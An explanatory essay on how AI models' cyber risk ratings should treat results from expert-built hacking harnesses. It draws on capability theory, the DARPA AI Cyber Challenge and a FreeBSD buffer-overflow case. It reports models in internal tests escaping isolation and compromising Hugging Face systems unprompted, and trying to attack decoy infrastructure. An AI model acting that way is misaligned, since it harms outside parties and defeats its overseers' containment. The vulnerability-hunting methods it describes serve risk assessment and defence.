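# Should the performance of expert-engineered systems count toward an AI model's cyber risk rating?

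## Cyber risk ratings and engineered hacking systems

A cyber risk rating is the level that a developer or public authority assigns to an AI model based on its potential to enable cyberattacks. The rating determines which safeguards the model needs, such as limits on who may use it or a delayed release. Raters rely heavily on tests in which a model looks for flaws in software or tries to break into practice networks. A model that does poorly when a tester only prompts it may do well inside software that security experts have spent months building around it. Whether the better result should count toward the rating is disputed.

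### One task in three set-ups

Finding a security flaw in a large codebase, such as an operating system's, means searching millions of lines of code for a mistake that could let an attacker read data or run commands that the system should refuse. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of such a mistake.

In the simplest set-up, a tester pastes part of the code into a chat window and asks the model whether it contains a flaw. The model here is the trained network alone, without any surrounding software, so it can only reply with text. It has only the code the tester picked, and it cannot run the program to check a suspicion. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise a flaw in code it is given, but a wrong answer shows little, because a human expert working from a printout would also miss a lot.

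A harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts, removes some of these limits. Many researchers call it a scaffold. A standard harness is general-purpose and needs little or no work specific to hacking. It is usually a coding assistant that an AI company sells to programmers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested one of Anthropic's models through such an assistant, Claude Code. They ran it in a container, an isolated computing environment that also held the project under test, and told the model to find a vulnerability. The model identified possible vulnerabilities, ran experiments to confirm or reject them, added debugging code where that helped, and finished with a bug report that contained either a working exploit or steps to reproduce the fault. The researchers focused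 on memory errors in programs written in languages such as C and C++, partly because automatic tools can verify them.

To decide where to look in a large codebase, Carlini and colleagues also had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. They then assigned a separate agent (a model that works in a harness and chooses its own next steps) to each file, starting with the highest-ranked. This made the agents less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times. A final agent went through the results and kept the reports of real, important bugs.

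Repetition and checking can raise a system's success rate without any change to the model. If each attempt at a flaw has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The gain depends on the attempts differing from one another and on a reliable check, since without one a person would have to read 100 reports, of which about 98 are worthless.

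Anthropic's arrangement was still simple, closer to a standard harness than to an engineered system. An engineered system is a model inside a harness that experts have built and tuned for cyber tasks over weeks or months. Security companies now build such systems as products. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes harnesses that use a mix of models to find bugs, write demonstration exploits and analyse malicious software. One company, Aisle, combines proprietary models with open-source models that it has trained further on its own security expertise. Its founder told Axios that the harness can search for bugs in well-defended code at a fraction of the cost of the brute-force approach. A cyber reasoning system is an engineered system that finds flaws, and sometimes exploits or repairs them, without human help while it runs. Teams built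 such systems for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by the US defence research agency DARPA.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. One way to do this is to build a better harness, and a simpler way is to give the model more time. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an example from ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can develop a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, into a full exploit. With the standard limit of 300 turns, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training for security work. The gap narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit to 600 turns, so testing only at 300 turns would have overstated the difference between the two models.

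The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what a better-built system would get from the same model. Nobody can measure it in full, because the better system may not exist yet. A tester who builds one learns only the gap's minimum size. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most advanced models, notes that developers have no standard method of elicitation, which makes their results on hacking exercises hard to compare.

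### What a rating triggers

A cyber risk rating is normally based on a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what resources, against what targets and why. Developers then describe the model abilities that would make the threat serious. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' thresholds cluster around two abilities: helping people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human intervention.

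OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches a level if it meets either of that level's two conditions.

| Level | Conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or else by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Security controls for the model; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against harmful action by the model itself before large-scale use inside the company |
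| Critical | A "tool-augmented" model can, with no human help, find and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many critical systems that are in real use and hardened; or the model, with only a broad goal to work from, can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

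A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no repair exists when an attacker first uses it. A hardened target is software or a network with strong, up-to-date defences. How strong they must be is a matter of judgement, since OpenAI gives no test for "reasonably hardened" and the Frontier Model Forum finds limited agreement in the industry on best practice in security. The Critical condition on zero-day exploits requires them in many systems and at all levels of severity, so a single impressive zero-day would not meet it. The alternative condition, on novel attack strategies, has no such requirement. The phrase "tool-augmented" means that at least one condition already concerns a model with some software around it, but OpenAI does not state how much software or expert labour the phrase allows.

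OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it could open a new route to such harm that has no ready precedent. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. No test score determines the level by itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results together with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The group and leadership would therefore have to decide how much weight to give a striking result from an engineered system.

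Safeguards against misuse can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and restricting some functions to users the company has vetted. Security controls protect the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), among other things. A thief who copied the parameters could run the model without monitoring and use further training to undo the refusals.

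A risk rating can affect a company's decisions before it is final. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. Because of that uncertainty, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and strengthened the isolation of its tests and the protection of the model's parameters.

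After confirming the Critical rating, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions at first. It released the model two days later, on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of saved copies and monitoring for unauthorised actions among its measures. In practice, then, the highest rating led to a delay and restrictions, and OpenAI went ahead once it judged its new safeguards sufficient. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the framework was being rewritten, but OpenAI still applied the same two Critical conditions to Astra in September.

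### The two positions

One position is that a high score from an engineered system reflects the knowledge of the engineers, who chose the tools, divided up the task and wrote the checks. On this view, a rating based on that score would blame the model for what skilled people did with it. Stanislav Fort, the founder of Aisle, comes close to this view in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, where he argues that the lasting advantage lies in the system that experts have built their knowledge into, not in the model. This conclusion favors Aisle, which sells such a system.

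The opposing position is that a state, or a comparable group with expert staff, money and months to prepare, can do the same engineering. A test without it therefore understates what such an attacker would get from the model, and the rating should assume that somebody will build the system. This assumption is close to OpenAI's stated aim of testing for what the adversary in its threat model could extract.

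### Credit, capability and added danger

The two sides are often answering different questions: who deserves credit for a result, what the model can do, or how much danger its release adds. The answers can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, experts build a system and test it on software with 20 known flaws. The system finds 12 of them with a new model inside and 1 with an older model. The new model finds none without the system.

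Credit for the 12 findings can't be divided cleanly between the system and the model. Removing the system eliminates all 12 findings, and going back to the older model eliminates 11, so either could be credited with nearly all of them. How to divide the credit matters for prizes, pay and reputations, but knowing the answer doesn't help a defender whose network is under attack.

The case for counting the system's performance is clearer when it comes to capability. The new model can do the steps that this system needs, and the older one mostly cannot. That difference is evidence about the new model even if it never found a flaw unaided. But it only shows what the model can do with this much help, so a rating would have to state the help along with the score.

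The danger of releasing a model depends on what attackers could use instead, which the test does not measure. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a given model than with the best available alternative. If the best alternative is the older model, the release lets an attacker who has the system find up to 11 more flaws. If anyone can already download another model that finds 11 flaws with the same system, the release adds 1. The new model's capability is the same in both cases. By these numbers, an attacker who has no such system and cannot build one gains nothing in either case.

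Results from real use mix these questions together. Several companies that used Claude Mythos Preview to search their software reported finding many weaknesses or working faster. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that earlier models might have found the same weaknesses, and that the rise in findings may partly reflect a sharp increase in spending. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software with the model, involves up to $100 million in usage credits. The rise is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model is more capable.

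Fort claims in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that Aisle's system matches Mythos at discovering zero-days while using widely available models. This claim raises a similar difficulty. If it is right, it suggests that access to Mythos would add less to discovery for someone who already has a system as good as Aisle's, but it does not show that Mythos is weak. The claim also concerns only finding flaws, and an attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

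OpenAI's framework partly separates a model's capability from the danger it adds. The model's cyber level depends on what it can do. OpenAI considers the models other companies have released, and the safeguards on them, later, when it decides how strong its own safeguards must be. Neither decision depends on how much credit the model deserves for a system's performance.

### What a wrong rating costs

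If a rating is too low, the developer leaves off safeguards that the model needs. Ordinary users may then get help with exploits that a stricter policy would have reserved for vetted researchers, and the developer may not protect the model's parameters well enough against theft. The mistake is permanent for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because nobody can recall the copies.

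A 2026 incident at OpenAI gives some idea of what safeguards prevent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in internal cyber tests bypassed the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to attack it. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards deliberately to test the full extent of cyber risk, not because of a mistaken rating. Based on later tests, it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. It also built decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without the public safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests.

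A rating that is too high leads to restrictions on people who would have used the model well. Attackers and defenders use the same skills to find flaws, and an automatic filter often cannot tell them apart. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced security requests, including bypassing authentication and linking several exploits together, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved users can obtain, completed 95 per cent. The difference shows how much help a restriction can take away, and with an inflated rating defenders would lose that help for little or no gain in safety. These requests were at the dangerous end of security work, so the figures do not show how often an ordinary defender meets a refusal.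 They also do not show that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, too severely.

Restrictions can prevent a considerable amount of useful security work. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system and three critical ones in a popular database. The kernel vulnerabilities could let an intruder gain greater privileges. Maintainers can now repair all of these flaws. Before Astra's release, OpenAI also warned that the safeguards could slow or stop tasks unrelated to security, especially long ones (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

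Developers can reduce this drawback by giving vetted defenders wider access, as OpenAI does through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. They can also loosen a restriction that proves too strict. OpenAI planned to do this with Astra by extending the advanced functions from the first testers to other approved defenders.

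## When a capability counts as the model's own

To credit the engineers with an engineered system's score, a rater must be able to separate what the model can do from what people added. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed drawing this line in different places.

### Ability under the right conditions

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from a traditional philosophical analysis of human abilities, in which a person can do whatever she would succeed at if she tried. They define a model as its architecture and parameters, and treat instructions, tools and other surrounding software as background conditions of the test, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects a vase.

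On the simplest definition, a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin reject this because a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the answer is right but the model has not added anything. Their own definition is, in slightly simplified form:

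*A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of tasks of kind X whenever it tries to do X.*

A model tries to do X when that aim is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the model has a mind. A tester can check this by altering the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when a 23 in the question becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is only reworded. Similarly, a security tester could repair the flaw in a piece of code, or leave the flaw and rename the variables. A model that is looking for flaws should stop reporting this one in the repaired code and keep reporting it in the renamed code. Otherwise it may only be repeating a bug report from its training data.

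This definition favours counting engineered performance. Success under one suitable set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, while a model that fails a plain test might have succeeded under other conditions. Harding and Sharadin also argue that a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions in which it does best, even if these differ between models. Success does not count if the model only repeats information from the prompt.

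Harding and Sharadin make one exception, for especially complex surrounding software, such as software that chains many model calls together. They think it appropriate to treat the model and this software together as a new model. Someone who credits the engineers could argue that the high score belongs to this new model and not to the original. However, Harding and Sharadin set no threshold of complexity, and they regard the boundary as largely a convention that evaluators should choose for its usefulness. Relabelling the system is of little use for a cyber risk rating, because it does not change what an attacker could build with access to the original model.

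### Competence and reach

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply this distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf find that language model researchers guard almost exclusively against mistaking good performance for competence. They also mention a student who cannot solve a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper.

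A harness may help a model as pen and paper help a person, by letting it use an ability it already has. In one dispute that Millière and Rathkopf describe, language models did well on analogies between strings of letters but worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Other researchers replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. If so, the tool removes an obstacle that has little to do with analogy. A debugger in a hacking harness is similar, because human experts would not want to work without one either. A library of exploit techniques that experts wrote for the system is harder to classify, since it may supply knowledge the model lacks, as a cheat's notes do in an exam.

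*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) distinguishes three kinds of capability, defined in terms of affordances, the resources and opportunities a system has for acting on the world.

| Kind of capability | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Everything the system could do given any hypothetical affordances | A chatbot in cold storage is still capable of conversation in this sense |
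| Contextual | What the system could do now, with the affordances it has | A system that could browse the web lacks this capability while it has no internet access |
| Reachable | What it could do with its present affordances and any others it could obtain from its present situation | A system that cannot add two six-digit numbers can go online and find a calculator |

Reachable capability is the most useful of these for a rating. A model that starts in a standard harness may be able to download a debugger and write its own scripts, so it can end up with more tools than the testers gave it. Absolute capability is too broad to settle whether the engineers' work should count, because the hypothetical affordances could include a finished hacking program, and then nearly any model that can type a command would qualify.

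Sharkey and colleagues also assess systems, not models alone, and count prompts and searchable databases as parts of the system. A model with no offensive skill may show some once its prompt contains documentation for hacking software, because it can learn from the prompt. They treat this as a change in absolute capability, whereas a program that passes one model's output to another changes only the affordances. An engineered system usually contains both kinds of addition. For Sharkey and colleagues, an expert handbook in the prompt produces a system with new capabilities, while for Harding and Sharadin it is normally another background condition. Most importantly for a rating, both accounts agree that a low score in a plain test cannot show that the ability is absent.

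### Drawing out and supplying

Engineers have a stronger claim to a result if they supplied an ability the model lacked than if they drew out one it already had. But a model with a latent ability may do as badly before any further training as a model without it, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found no clear way to tell whether scaffolding had revealed a capability or the model had acquired it on the spot from a well-designed prompt.

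*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers a workable criterion. The paper discusses further training, but the criterion also applies to harnesses. A language model gives some probability to a vast number of texts, so the fact that it could in principle write a given exploit means little, since a program that picks words at random could too. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and computation. By that standard, a harness draws out an ability if it helps the model do more reliably what it could already do within a stated budget. It supplies an ability if the model could not have done the task within that budget without the harness.

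Whether a capability counts as the model's own can depend on the attacker's budget. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 yields a working exploit, that the attempts are independent, and that a reliable check identifies the successes. An attacker who can afford 10 attempts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting an exploit. One who can afford 50,000 has a chance of 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. A harness that makes the model succeed at the first attempt would save the second attacker some money, but it would give the first attacker an exploit they would otherwise almost certainly not get. A claim that a model lacks an ability is therefore incomplete without the budget the model had.

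Long tasks make it harder to decide whether a capability is the model's own. Suppose an attack takes ten consecutive steps and the model has a one-in-ten chance at each. Without help, one run in ten billion succeeds. If a harness checks each step, saves the progress and repeats failed steps, the attack takes about 100 step attempts on average. The model carries out every step, and the harness adds only checking and memory. Li and Liu would place this closer to creating a capability, because the harness changes the process that generates the attempts. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model had the ability all along and the harness provided good conditions. Exploits often take several dependent steps, so this disagreement applies to much of what engineered systems do.

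### Four tests

A rater can look for evidence in the system's design and in further experiments. Four tests are practical, although each can give the wrong answer.

*Does the harness supply the decisive knowledge?* *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) shows how to measure part of this. Models were given customer-service tasks with either a prewritten plan for the specific task or a shuffled text of the same length. In 265 matched comparisons, the plan raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90 per cent interval, 1.15 to 13.36), so the plan's content mattered, not just the extra text. A tester could likewise replace the expert instructions in a hacking harness with shuffled text of the same length. The test's weakness is that the model may still do most of the work even when the harness supplies the decisive knowledge. A plan only helps a model that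 needs it and can carry it out, and one of the models in the experiment gained almost nothing.

One test is whether the system works on unseen targets. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition because it cannot handle new cases. A harness full of rules for last year's flaws would have the same limitation. Success on new software is unlikely to come from such rules, but it does not show that the ability belongs to the model, since conventional security tools also work on unseen software without any model. Not every attacker needs a system that generalises, either. Harding and Sharadin imagine a vase expert who has only memorised which vases are genuine, and who can still do the job for an auctioneer as long as no new vases come in. Similarly, a harness that works on only one popular browser could do a lot of damage.

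If a system gets the same result with a weaker model, the harness is probably responsible for it. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) describes a harness for a version of Battleship with unreliable answers, tested over 54 games with each set-up. A version that tracked the likely positions of ships and planned its moves won 74.1 per cent of games without calling a language model. A more elaborate version, which consulted a small language model on 4.3 per cent of turns, won 53.7 per cent. A good score from the second version would be very weak evidence of its model's ability.

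The same experiment shows the limits of swapping models. GPT-5-mini, playing without the harness's tracking and planning, won 77.8 per cent of games. A harness can therefore fully handle a task that a stronger model could have done alone. A score that falls sharply with a weaker model is also ambiguous, because that model may lack the skill or may only be unable to operate the harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) describes how a harness that is too demanding for a model can hide the model's underlying abilities. The choice of models also matters, because *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the benefit of complex harnesses on software engineering tasks generally shrinks as models improve.

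If an ability takes little effort to draw out, the model probably already had it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. According to *Bits That Count*, drawing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and sometimes a single example is enough. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability but would face a higher barrier if the model lacked it.

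These experiments measured information absorbed in training, however, not months of expert labour. Engineers may spend months connecting tools and making them run reliably without adding any knowledge of hacking, while an expert who knows where a flaw is can reveal it in one line. Drawing out a capability also takes less effort once somebody publishes a method. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that developers and users have sometimes drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release. The first team's effort is therefore a poor guide to how much effort others will need later.

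### Hard cases

The tests conflict most in four kinds of system.

Some harnesses point the model at the faulty function, as Aisle did in an experiment with isolated functions. Suppose the program has 100,000 functions. If a person who knows the answer selects the right one, that person has done the searching, and the result shows only that the model can recognise a flaw. If the harness submits all 100,000 functions in turn, it gives the model no information about where the flaw is, and the search becomes a matter of computing cost. But a model that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound functions would produce about 1,000 false reports, and the system finds the flaw only if the model or an automatic check can separate the real report from the false ones. The model can also select the target itself, as when Carlini and colleagues had it rank files by how likely they were to contain a bug.

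In other systems, the model only writes inputs for a fuzzer, a conventional testing tool that finds flaws by running a program on huge numbers of inputs and watching for crashes. If the fuzzer does equally well with random inputs or a weaker model's inputs, the model has added little, much as in the Battleship experiment. But if the program accepts only an elaborate file format and only the stronger model's inputs get past the first checks, the model has contributed a step that the discovery needed. A rating should describe this as an ability to write valid inputs. If the model had installed and run the fuzzer itself from a standard harness, finding the flaw would be within its reachable capabilities, as adding is for a system that can get to a calculator.

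Fine-tuning on exploit data changes the parameters, so Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model. They accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, and they suggest using the computing budget to measure how hard the ability is to draw out. If the model was trained on a large collection of worked exploits, it is more plausible that the data supplied the skill. Extra turns narrowed the gap between OpenAI's general-purpose and cyber-trained models, which suggests that the training partly helped the model reach sooner what the general-purpose model could reach anyway. With an open-weight model, it matters little whether the skill came from the original model or the data, because anyone who has the data can do the training.

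Finally, the model may have written the harness itself, as AI did for most of at least one competition system. The expertise in such a harness came from the model, which favours counting the result as the model's own. The effort test is harder to interpret here, since the work may have taken few human hours but a lot of computation. Reachable capability fits this case well because it includes affordances that a system can create for itself, but the model has to get there from its starting position. If engineers specified the design, rejected the bad versions and decided when to stop, they contributed as well. A tester could find out how much by giving a fresh copy of the model only the goal and an ordinary computer. The question is more complicated if a strong model writes the harness and a weaker one runs in it. The weaker model could not have built the harness, but an attacker who obtains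 a copy of the harness can still run the weaker model in it.

### Whether a rating needs an owner for the ability

A rating of danger might avoid these questions by relying on claims about what users can do with a model, without deciding whose ability it is. Harding and Sharadin distinguish such claims from claims about what the model itself can do. Even if a model cannot create malware, inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware using it. Harding and Sharadin leave claims about users for other work.

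Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes an approach of this kind. It defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper limit on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. To cover human misuse, a group of testers, called a red team, plays the attackers. The developer asks whether the team has at least as much labour and skill as the people it represents. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, would probably have more of both than the likely pool of lone terrorists. The developer does not have to divide the result between the model and the red team.

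A rating based on what users can do with a model would need a threat model and an estimate of uplift, because an expert who can write an exploit unaided can also write it while using a model. The rating would also need updating. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably cannot assemble a red team to match the whole machine learning research community, so an estimate for an openly released model can become too low as harnesses improve.

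Asking whether a capability is the model's own still helps with prediction. An ability that is mainly in the parameters stays with the model if someone steals it or puts it into a harness that doesn't exist yet. If the ability is mainly in the harness, restricting the model may achieve little, because an attacker who has the harness could use it with another model. Raters also have to apply the thresholds as written, and OpenAI's Critical condition refers to a "tool-augmented" model, so somebody must decide how much the tools may contribute. A developer could do this without a theory of ability by stating in advance which tools, what expert knowledge and how many weeks of engineering the rating assumes.

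## The case that engineered performance reflects the engineers

The argument that a high score from an engineered system measures the engineers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A cyber risk rating should describe the model.
2. Results that a model reaches only after months of expert work depend mainly on that work.
3. Nobody can reproduce such results or compare them across models.
4. Such results should therefore not count toward the rating.

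People who hold this view can also object that counting engineered results might give high ratings to cheap, old models that anyone can download.

### Premise 1: a rating should describe the model

A developer decides how to train, protect and release a model, but has no control over the harnesses that other people build around it. A rating that changed with every new harness would also be hard to plan for. These are good reasons to rate the model itself, and people who think engineered performance should count can accept them.

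However, the premise excludes less than it seems to, because a model's performance inside a particular system is also a fact about the model, much as the speed an engine gives a particular car is a fact about the engine. Excluding that performance from the rating would require showing that it reveals little about the model, and that argument depends on the second premise.

### Premise 2: the results depend mainly on expert work

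DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is the largest source of evidence on this premise, because teams with equal budgets built very different systems. The contest began in 2023 with 42 teams, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models, and its system ran for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed what happened from the systems' code, the competition database and discussions with the organisers and all seven teams. Some of the researchers had competed in the final or helped to organise it.

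The scored tasks used 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, with 63 known flaws, most of them written by hand to imitate past ones. A system earned 1 to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, and 3 to 6 points for a repair that removed the flaw and kept the program working. It could earn up to 1 point for judging whether another tool's bug report was valid, and could gain or lose up to 7 points for linking its findings about the same flaw. A submission's value fell over time to as little as half, and a high share of wrong submissions reduced the score for the whole task.

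| Team (system) | Total score | Points for finding flaws | Points for repairs | Spent on models | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $29,400 | Failed silently on one Java project |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $21,100 | Stalled after the third of seven phases |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $11,500 | Stalled after the fourth phase; many wrong repairs |
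| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $12,200 | Many wrong repairs |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $2,900 | Wrong setting for the model budget |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $1,100 | A submission bug lost most repair points |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $600 | The main scheduling machine ran out of memory |

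At first sight, the results support the premise. All the teams could buy the same models, yet the best score was about 41 times the worst, so how the teams built and ran their systems mattered.

But Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the stability of the systems, which had little to do with expertise in hacking. One project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, and this probably caused both Buttercup and RoboDuck to stall. Accuracy also mattered, since Theori would have finished second without its penalty for wrong submissions. A low score in this final is therefore weak evidence about a team's security knowledge, and even weaker evidence about the models it used. A high score is more informative, because a system is unlikely to find and repair dozens of flaws by luck.

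The total score also exaggerates how much the systems differ at finding flaws, the part closest to what an attacker does. Excluding Lacrosse, the totals range from 105.0 to 392.8, but the points for finding flaws range only from 47.8 to 79.6. Atlantis earned about 78 per cent of its total from repairs and linking its findings.

BugBuster is the best evidence that engineered performance reflects the engineers. It earned the second-most points for finding flaws but spent only about $1,100 on models, because its builders relied on conventional fuzzing and program analysis and used models mainly to write starting inputs. It would be a mistake to credit its score to a language model.

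The tasks suited that approach. When Zhang and colleagues ran conventional fuzzing alone, without a language model, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. But six of the finalists' systems each found between 7 and 16 of the flaws that fuzzing missed, and together they found 22. Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to the language models. Some of these flaws could be reached only with input that matched a strict pattern or decompressed correctly. Random changes rarely produce such input, but a model can read the code and work out what it requires.

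Claude Code, a standard harness, also did well at repairing flaws, which was one part of the work. It correctly repaired 33 of the 63 when given an input that triggered each flaw and the resulting crash report, for about $120 in model fees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only such widely available techniques would have finished in the top three. Much of the engineers' advantage thus came from keeping a large system running, which other engineers could also learn to do.

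The final is a limited test of the premise. The teams chose different models, with Trail of Bits spending nearly all of its model budget with Anthropic and Theori spending most of its budget with OpenAI. Model spending correlated closely with final rank, but the cause is unclear, since a system that crashes early also stops spending. Nobody removed one component at a time to measure its contribution. The systems only had to trigger a fault and repair it, so the final gives no direct evidence about taking over a computer or moving through a defended network.

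### How much expert work a system needs

The system that won a two-year competition took a great deal of work. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the report on it, has 46 authors, and each team received $100,000 of computing and $150,000 of model credits for development alone. If every good result needed that much, the premise that engineered performance reflects the engineers would be fairly convincing.

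FuzzingBrain needed much less engineering. AI wrote over 90 per cent of its code, and its team was among the smallest in the final. The system had 23 separate strategies for finding and repairing flaws, each written as a simple program. It came fourth overall, but scored 52.3 points for finding flaws, almost the same as the 52.4 scored by Buttercup, which came second.

This weakens the claim that experts have to build such systems by hand, though it doesn't show that a novice could have done it. The team came from academic research, and its members still chose the strategies and decided what to submit. Only 23 per cent of the system's repairs were correct, which suggests that more care would have helped. The system also used $63,200 of cloud computing, more than any other except Atlantis. But AI models from 2025 wrote the system's code, and newer models program much better, so people would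 probably have less to do now.

### Small models and the FreeBSD flaw

A dispute in April 2026 over how much weak models can do with the right help also tested this premise. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview along with several software flaws that the model had found. The best known was a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, an operating system. The server sets aside 128 bytes of memory, fills 32 of them, and then copies a user's credential into the remaining 96 without checking that it fits. An attacker can send a longer credential, overwrite nearby memory and take full control of the machine.

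Aisle, Fort's company, isolated the faulty function and gave it to eight models. In the prompt, Aisle explained that the function handled credentials from the network and that the credential's length came from the incoming message. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. That flaw depends on what happens when very large sequence numbers wrap around. One model worked out the whole mechanism, another worked out part of it, and a third, Qwen3 32B, described the code as robust.

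Fort presented the results as evidence that the system matters more than the model. But this experiment did not test a system, because people had already done the searching. Fort acknowledges this, calling the results an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and adds that the results do not show Mythos is weak.

Two days later, Fort added a test suggested by a reader, Chase Brower, who had noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD's developers repaired the function. Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired version. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. All six had found the real flaw in every run on the unrepaired version.

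The false reports make the perfect detection rate much less impressive. By these figures, a report of a flaw is only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw is present as when it is absent. If one function in 1,000 contains such a flaw, a report raises the probability from 0.1 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because a repaired function closely resembles the faulty one and is unusually easy to misjudge. Fort argued that the errors confirm the need for a good system to filter the reports. That is reasonable, but Fort had also presented the earlier successes as evidence for the system, so the thesis needs a different test, in which some results would count against it.

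Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a test closer to a real search. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and eight attempts to find it. A model put the right function first and explained part of the mechanism in only 3 of the 80 attempts, and no attempt gave a complete explanation. The results improved greatly when Semgrep supplied only the faulty function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each explained part of the FreeBSD flaw's mechanism in all eight of their attempts.

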